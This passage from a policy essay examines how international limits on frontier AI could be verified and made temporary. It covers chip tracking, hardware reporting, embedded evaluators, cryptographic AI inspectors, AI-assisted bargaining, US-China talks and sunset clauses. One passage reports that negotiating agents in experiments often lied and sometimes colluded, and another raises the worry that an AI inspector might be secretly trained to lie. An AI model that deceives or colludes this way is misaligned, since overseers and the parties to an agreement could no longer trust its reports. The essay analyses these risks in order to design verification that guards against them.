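New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the essential lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

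Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its public catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

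A satellite survey can check a high limit on training better than a low one. Four of the eight proposals cap training, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 chips perform 10^24 operations in about three days, 10^25 in a month and 10^27 in eight years. A survey that found no undeclared large site would therefore be strong evidence that nobody was breaking the highest cap at a single hidden site, but weak evidence that nobody was breaking the lowest.

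Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the task most likely to become impossible as developers need less computing power. But their 10-megawatt figure comes from one public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. If countries tracked every new chip, they would need to search for existing ones only once, when the agreement began.

Governments could start checking individual chips sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to confirm where exported chips are, who uses them and what for, all of which governments could introduce in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American export controls but think they could help to monitor later agreements.

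A chip's location is fairly simple to test. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The test can show that a chip has not left the country, but not what the chip is being used for.

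### Hardware that reports its use

Inspectors could use measurements from a chip itself to learn what it is doing. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters for debugging, not to provide evidence that would convince a foreign government. Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Secure metering inside chips might take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. An agreement signed today might have to do without it for five and a half to eight years.

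Devices outside the chip could arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues think companies could design and build some within months. These devices would be simpler than AI chips, so rival countries could inspect them or make them together. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a data centre's network traffic for later checking. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 can be used to check the work its owner declared. Both papers are early research.

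Even accurate monitoring software can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when data-centre operators cooperated. Suppose it examines 1,000 jobs, 10 of which break the rules, and classifies both permitted and forbidden jobs correctly 95% of the time. It will flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones. Fewer than one alarm in six will be real, so an alarm justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

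### Inspectors and witnesses

Ansari classes physical inspection as ready to use, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access to a site can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. An inspector can count machines, check seals and compare records with equipment. But inspections take a lot of labour, and each shows only what was happening at the time of the visit. One treaty proposal, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), would have an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, information security and company governance.

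*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three, which governments could set up soonest, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Several weak layers can be strong in combination. For example, if each of the six had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one caught it.

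A long slowdown might need limits on research, which are harder to check than limits on computing because a better training method may be a page of mathematics and lack the physical trace that a computer leaves. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor where AI researchers work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which explores how countries might check limits on research, acknowledges that someone could use the same mechanisms to do harm.

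### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company, which he called the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. The evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, employee-like access in October 2026. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove confidential information. METR may then disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on what it removed.

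The first results came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

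The arrangement did allow public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

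These evaluators can establish far more than an outsider can, but a rival company has to take their word for much of it. If the parties to a slowdown needed to know within weeks whether one of them had sped up, a delayed report might come too late. The companies also accepted evaluators voluntarily, so without the legal requirement that Amodei wants, either company could end the arrangement.

### Inspectors that report only a verdict

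Anthropic's redactions illustrate a general problem: the evidence that would best reassure a competitor may also help it to catch up. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check secrets without revealing them. It uses a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from a file. The string does not reveal what is in the file, but anyone who later receives the file can confirm that it is the same one. The process would go roughly as follows:

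1. A monitored data centre issues commitments for the models, data and code it uses.
2. The developer sends the files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments.
4. They run the other country's tests, which the developer can't see.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Fixed tests could answer questions such as how much computing power a training run used. An AI inspector could answer less well-defined ones, such as whether a project amounts to forbidden research, by reading a laboratory's internal records. A human inspector would remember trade secrets, but the two countries could erase the AI afterwards. Each yes-or-no verdict would also carry at most one bit of information, so the countries could limit what they revealed by agreeing on the questions in advance.

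Nobody has yet built such a system for an AI treaty. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the relevant security features in AI chips did not yet support work spread over many chips, which frontier training requires. Each country would also want proof that the other had not secretly trained an AI inspector to lie, and researchers can't yet read a model's goals reliably enough to provide that proof. Countries could use separate inspectors and send any disagreement to human judges, but this would reduce the secrecy that made AI inspectors attractive.

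### AI-assisted bargaining

AI might also help competitors find agreements. Two hundred countries and companies form 19,900 pairs, far too many for diplomats to negotiate over in detail. AI agents could explore them all and make conditional offers, such as a promise to wait 60 days before using new models for research if four named rivals do the same. Companies that would slow down only if others did too could learn this about each other without any of them having to slow down first.

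Fast bargaining has its own dangers. In the experiments described earlier, agents bidding for contracts often lied, and agents that met repeatedly in auctions sometimes colluded. Negotiators would therefore need verification before and after signing, and people outside the deal would need some protection from it.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends developing AI tools for deal-making early, because some agreements, such as a promise to share power after AGI arrives, may be possible only before it does. For example, two countries might compete for a prize worth 100, and racing would waste 20 of it. If they are equally likely to win, each expects 40 from a race, so both would prefer to take 50 each. If one later becomes 90% likely to win, it expects 72 from a race and its rival expects 8. Both would still gain from a split of 80 and 20, but the leader would no longer accept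 50.

The winner would also have a strong reason to break its promise once it had won. In theory, software can solve this problem. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate even in a game played only once. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, so no outsider has to punish cheating. But each player must be able to read the other's program and be sure that it is the one actually running. Reading the program is very difficult with today's AI systems, and confirming that it is the one running would again require inspecting hardware.

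### When the treaty becomes the lock-in

MacAskill applies the same idea to armed forces when he suggests that two countries build their military and police AI to obey a shared treaty. In the Forethought essay on path-dependence, he writes that some such treaties would probably benefit both sides because they could avoid the waste of war and economic conflict. He also notes that a treaty like this could bind the countries indefinitely, though the useful ones need not.

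Whether this replaces lock-in or produces it depends on who can end the treaty:

- If either country can leave after giving notice, the AI systems merely make a revocable agreement more reliable.
- If both governments must consent, the treaty resembles a contract between them. Their citizens may be unable to escape it, since a new government in one country would still need the other's permission.
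- If nobody can end it, the treaty is as entrenched as any constitution enforced by AI.

An easy exit would ruin the deals that most need AI enforcement. In the example of the two countries, a right to leave would let the winner keep everything as soon as it had won. To share power reliably, both countries would have to give up that right, so the treaty would itself be a form of entrenchment. It might still be better than a single ruler, because two governments with different values would keep more possibilities open than one. The two governments could also agree to protect each other from their own citizens.

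Verification without AI enforcers has a milder version of the problem. A body that can locate every advanced chip and switch chips off has a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise both information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose three governments must all agree to shut down a data centre. If each has an independent 10% chance of supporting a wrongful shutdown, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time. But if each also has a 10% chance of refusing a necessary one, at least one will block it 27% of the time.

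### Parties that agreement cannot reach

An agreement holds only if each party prefers it to conflict. Verification can therefore end negative-sum competition, but it can't make an agreement hold with a power-maximising agent, or with a fanatic who values a rival's defeat more than any concession. Faster bargaining doesn't help in these cases either, because no terms would be acceptable to both sides.

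Verification might still reveal such an agent early enough for the others to stop it. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation out of their analysis. The other parties would need enough combined strength to act, and would have to keep it for as long as such agents might appear. With better coordination, they would no longer have to police everyone who benefits from the agreement, so they could maintain less standing power, but they would still need some.

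Newcomers pose a similar difficulty, even if they are reasonable. An agreement among today's leading companies doesn't bind one founded next year, and as AI development requires less computing power, more groups become able to do what the agreement forbids. Several draft treaties would address this by having members sell chips and chip-making equipment only to buyers inside the monitoring system, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade in CFCs with outsiders. This would give newcomers a reason to join, but on terms that others had already set. A country that left might also lose access to new chips, so the agreement would be less voluntary than its exit clause suggested.

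### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun talks on AI safety, but not on verifiable limits. They agreed to a new round of talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) and held the first dialogue in September (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok 2026) reported that the two sides agreed to continue and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Mistrust, including accusations of AI theft, remained an obstacle. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive.

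*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit between the US and Chinese presidents in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did agree to set up a communication channel and hold another round of talks in November, according to Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each side would still choose what to disclose through it.

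Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The agreement would also be hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to be verifiable only to a limited extent, even after five years of serious work.

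## Sunset clauses and review triggers

A body that polices AI developers doesn't have to be permanent. The law or treaty that creates it can include a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. It can also include a review trigger, a stated event or measurement that forces people to reconsider the rule. These clauses are the most direct answer to the charge that fear of competition would keep today's institutions in control indefinitely, but they may let a rule lapse while the danger remains.

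### Who decides, and what happens by default

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, observes that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. This matters because doing nothing is much easier than passing a law. In 1789 the American congressman Elbridge Gerry argued for putting an end date on a law that taxed imports. He said that without one, the president or a single chamber of Congress could block the law's repeal. An end date lets either of them block its renewal instead.

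An AI rule could limit itself in several ways.

| Design | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | The people who write the rule | The rule ends |
| Ordinary sunset clause | The legislature, by a vote before the date | The rule ends |
| Rising majorities | The legislature, which needs more votes at each renewal | The rule ends |
| Scheduled review | Reviewers report, and the legislature decides whether to change anything | The rule continues |
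| Trigger | Whoever takes the measurement or confirms the event | The existing arrangement continues |
| Shrinking powers | An assessor who measures the risk | The authority keeps its current powers |

Renewing a rule might require half the votes at first, then three-fifths, then two-thirds, so that it would need broader support the longer it bound people who had never voted for it. An inspectorate's powers might also shrink over time. It might start with authority to halt training, keep only the right to inspect once three years had passed without a serious incident, and later only collect incident reports.

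How well a trigger works depends heavily on who controls the event that sets it off. For example, an administration that wanted to prolong the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could leave posts in the new department empty.

The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1998, bans mining in Antarctica. The ban has no end date, though people often mistake the protocol's review clause for one. From 2048, any country with a vote on Antarctic affairs can call a conference to review the protocol, but if none does, the ban continues. Amending the protocol at such a conference would take a majority of all members, including three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote when governments agreed the protocol in 1991. All 26 would then have to ratify the change. The ban would also stay until binding rules on mining were in force. But if an amendment hadn't taken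 effect within three years of being approved, any member could give notice and leave two years later.

This combination protects the ban well and still gives a frustrated country a way out. But a 50-year wait would be far too long for AI, because a rule written today may be obsolete within a few years.

### How temporary laws have fared

Temporary laws are old and common. According to Gersen, most colonial legislatures in America had committees to report on laws about to expire by the mid-1770s. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to alert the public.

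Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators know little at first and the public may overreact. Repeated votes also give companies a reason to be honest, since legislators can punish a company that misled them last time. But Gersen adds that entrenchment may work better where the first decision is likely to be right.

One objection is that companies need stable rules. Ranchordás notes in *The Innovation State* (2015) that regulators seem to aim for a kind of legal certainty that doesn't fit the uncertainty of innovation. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), Ranchordás suggests that laws may need some temporary uncertainty to keep up with society, and so to provide enough certainty in the long run.

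There is less evidence than theory about sunset clauses. Gersen had only anecdotal evidence that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring, but let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire. About half of the US states passed sunset laws for agencies or regulations from 1976, but enthusiasm soon faded because the reviews were costly and their benefits uncertain. Kysar (2011) disputes the main theoretical advantage, arguing that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

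A more favourable study of American states covers 1963 to 2022. Its co-author Quandt concludes in *The economic effects of sunset laws* that sunsets work best when expiry is a credible threat and renewal is an active choice. Sunsets for whole agencies had the most consistent benefits. But the study examined whether sunsets make government leaner and more efficient, according to *New Research* from the Cicero Institute, the think tank where Quandt works. That is a different question from whether a safety rule survives for as long as people need it.

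A sunset clause may also help a law to pass. *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (Fagan and Bilgel, 2015) estimates that adding one to a bill in Congress raises its chance of passing by 60% on average, and by about 20% for bills that already had one. Sponsors may add sunsets to bills that are in trouble, so simply comparing bills with and without them would mislead. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used differences in how many children legislators had, assuming that this influences the use of sunsets but doesn't otherwise affect a bill's chances. The estimate depends on that assumption, but if it is roughly right, the realistic alternative to a temporary AI law may sometimes be no law.

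### Surveillance powers and assault weapons

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including their exchanges with Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and has had to renew it periodically, which it has done after long debates. CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* called extending it "a regular ritual" after Congress did so twice within ten days in spring 2026.

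In June 2026 the House rejected another temporary extension of the surveillance law by 218 votes to 198, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A key U.S. government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Most Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, and some Republicans wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about Americans. The law expired on 12 June. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported on 20 November that Congress still hadn't renewed it.

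The surveillance continued anyway. A special court had approved the programme for another year in March, and the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, says these approvals last until their own end date even if the law expires. Before the deadline, the Speaker of the House had warned that about 65% of the president's daily security briefing depended on Section 702. A month after it passed, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found little urgency in Congress, probably in part because collection hadn't stopped.

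An AI law could copy this arrangement by keeping the conditions in existing licences valid for a year after the law lapsed. That would prevent a political deadlock from ending all protection overnight, but it would also weaken the deadline, as happened with Section 702.

By contrast, Congress let its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse when the ban's ten-year limit ran out in 2004. Some members wanted to make the ban permanent, but it expired after lobbying by the National Rifle Association in an election year.

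Officials under presidents of both parties pressed for Section 702 to be renewed, whereas a powerful lobby opposed renewing the weapons ban. An AI licensing law would probably be more like the weapons ban, because the companies it restricted would be rich and well organised, while its benefits would be spread across everyone. Sunset clauses may therefore be more likely to end safety rules than security powers. The exception would be a licensing law that large laboratories came to value because it kept out new rivals, as guild masters valued their guilds' barriers to entry.

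### Review and expiry clauses in AI laws

The European Union's AI Act relies on scheduled reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112* gives the timetable as it stood before amendments in July 2026:

- Once a year, for as long as it holds certain delegated powers, the Commission considers whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses.
- By August 2028, and every four years after that, it reports on whether supervision works and whether the lists need new categories.
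- By August 2029, and every four years after that, it publishes a review of the whole law, with proposed amendments where appropriate.
- By August 2031, it assesses how well authorities have enforced the law.

The article contains no expiry date, so a rule that the Commission found useless would stay until legislators changed it. However, the reports due from 2028 must cover how many companies enter the market and how many of them are small or medium-sized. This could reveal whether the law was starting to protect established companies, as guild rules did.

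Legislators postponed the main duties for high-risk systems without waiting for those reports. Under an amending regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026), duties that were due to apply from August 2026 will now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A review clause therefore doesn't stop legislators from weakening a rule before the review, or even before the rule takes effect.

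California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also requires regular review. From 2027, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of terms such as "frontier model".

One prominent American proposal with an end date would have restrained regulators instead of developers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Because AI is changing so fast, the ban might have lasted for most of the period in which the states' laws could have made a difference.

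### Waiting for the end date

Competitors respond to a known end date before it arrives. In the earlier game, two companies restrain themselves only because each expects the other's restraint to continue. If both know that their agreement will end after exactly five years, neither has any future cooperation to lose in the fifth year, so both break the agreement then. Since both expect this, they also have nothing to lose by breaking it in the fourth year, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agreement with a 56% chance of surviving each year would hold better, even though it would last only a little over two years on average.

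A chance of renewal can solve this problem. Suppose the agreement can't end early, and let r be the chance of renewal every five years. Compared with having no agreement, keeping it is worth 2 points a year, and breaking it is worth 4 points once. At a discount factor of 0.9, the value of starting a new term is

V = 8.19/(1 − 0.59r).

A company will keep the agreement in the last year of a term if 2 + 0.9rV is at least 4, which requires r to be at least 23%. If breaking the agreement alone earned 9 points instead of 5, r would have to be about 55%.

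Critics of permanent control object to the same expectation of renewal that makes a rule effective. But judging by these figures, a rule could restrain people while it lasts even if it had a real chance of ending.

Fines can make companies obey a law until it expires, but they don't stop companies from preparing for its expiry. Suppose a five-year law caps the computing power used to train any one model, and a company doubles its stock of chips every year. When the cap lapses, the company has 32 times as many chips as when the cap began. It could then make in one jump the advances that the law had held back, leaving little time to test each step. A law that also limited the number of chips would make the jump smaller.

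Gersen describes another way an end date can weaken a rule, which is that companies may put off expensive changes if they expect the rule to lapse. When renewal comes up, the rule appears to have achieved little, so legislators may end it even though it would have worked well if everyone had expected it to last. This problem matters less when the date is distant, because people then treat the rule as permanent. It also matters less when the rule is meant to gain time for outside research, such as work on controlling AI, which can continue whatever companies expect.

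### A licensing rule with a five-year term

Suppose a legislature requires a licence to train the most capable AI models, and the rule expires every five years unless renewed. The danger will last 15 years, though nobody knows this. The legislature should therefore renew the rule in years 5 and 10 and let it expire in year 15.

Support for renewal at each vote varies randomly around an average of 65% while the danger lasts and 50% afterwards, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The legislature could require a simple majority, a two-thirds majority, or a threshold that rises from half to three-fifths to two-thirds and then stays there.

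Alternatively, the rule could continue until an outside body finds that the danger has passed. At each five-year review, this body has a 5% chance of declaring the danger over too early. Once the danger has passed, it has a 70% chance of recognising this. All these numbers are invented, and each decision is independent.

| How the rule ends | Chance of lasting through a 15-year danger | Chance of lasting through a 30-year danger | Expected unnecessary years if it lasts |
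|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority fails to renew | 94% | 86% | 5 |
| Two-thirds fail to renew | 17% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Rising majority fails to renew | 71% | 5% | 0.1 |
| Outside body finds the danger has passed | 90% | 77% | 2.1 |

Requiring a two-thirds vote for renewal would usually end a rule at the first vote, even with average support of 65%, because opponents would need only a little over a third of the votes to block it. The same threshold protects existing rules when a constitution requires it for amendments, since it then applies to changing the rules rather than keeping them.

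Rising majorities work well when the danger is short-lived, such as a problem that researchers are likely to solve within a decade or so. They are a poor fit for value erosion in general, which could continue indefinitely.

Simple majorities protect people reliably in this example, but they are slow to end the rule once the danger has passed. They are also vulnerable to lobbying. If companies reduced average support during the danger from 65% to 55%, the chance that the rule would last all 15 years would fall from 94% to 54%.

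The outside body looks like the best choice if the danger might last for decades, provided it stays independent. If officials who benefited from licensing gained influence over it, the rule could outlast the danger by decades, as in the earlier example of an authority that could usually persuade its judges. A government could also keep the rule in force indefinitely by abolishing the body or refusing to appoint its members. Making the rule expire unless the body finds that the danger continues would prevent this, but a government that disliked the rule could then end it the same way.

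It may be better for the outside body to inform the vote than to replace it. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which studies sunset clauses in emergency laws, considers reviews central to whether such clauses work. Suppose the body published its findings before each simple-majority vote, and this lowered average support for renewal from 50% to 40% once the danger had passed. The expected delay in ending the rule would fall from five years to about seven months. Legislators could still ignore the findings, as they did with the hiring tax credit, but they would have to do so in public.

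### Bootstrapping to viatopia

The pauses that MacAskill hopes will lead to viatopia would start much shorter. In his example, the leading country pauses frontier AI development for one month. Its leaders might then decide they need another month to think, and later a few more months.

A month's pause is easier to accept than a ban lasting decades, and the leading country might be able to pause alone without losing its lead. People would decide on each extension using what they had learned by then and advice from better AI than today's. MacAskill applies the same idea to a global convention with one month to write a constitution for a world with AGI. The convention could adopt a one-year constitution and then renegotiate.

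MacAskill presents this as the positive version of lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each period in power to secure a longer one. Jacob Watts, a commenter, replied that the convention could itself slide gradually into lock-in, first for a month, then for a year, and so on. He also questioned why the periods of reflection should keep growing. A ruler who wants power has an obvious reason to use it to get more, but people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue.

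Another commenter, OscarD, liked the proposal but thought people who want faster AI progress might see it as a slippery slope towards a very long pause. Telling them that a short pause could get longer might make them oppose even the first month. He didn't think this justified hiding the plan.

More time doesn't guarantee more reflection, either. Congress repeatedly gave itself more time on Section 702 in 2026 without settling whether agencies should need warrants to search for Americans' communications.

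Whether the pause becomes lock-in probably depends on whom each extension disadvantages. A country that pauses only its own AI development gives up part of its lead every month, so it has a reason to end the pause when it is no longer useful. A country that can make its rivals pause too may lose nothing by extending, and could protect its lead for as long as the pause continues. Members of a constitutional convention would be similarly tempted to extend the temporary constitution if they governed under it while negotiating its replacement.
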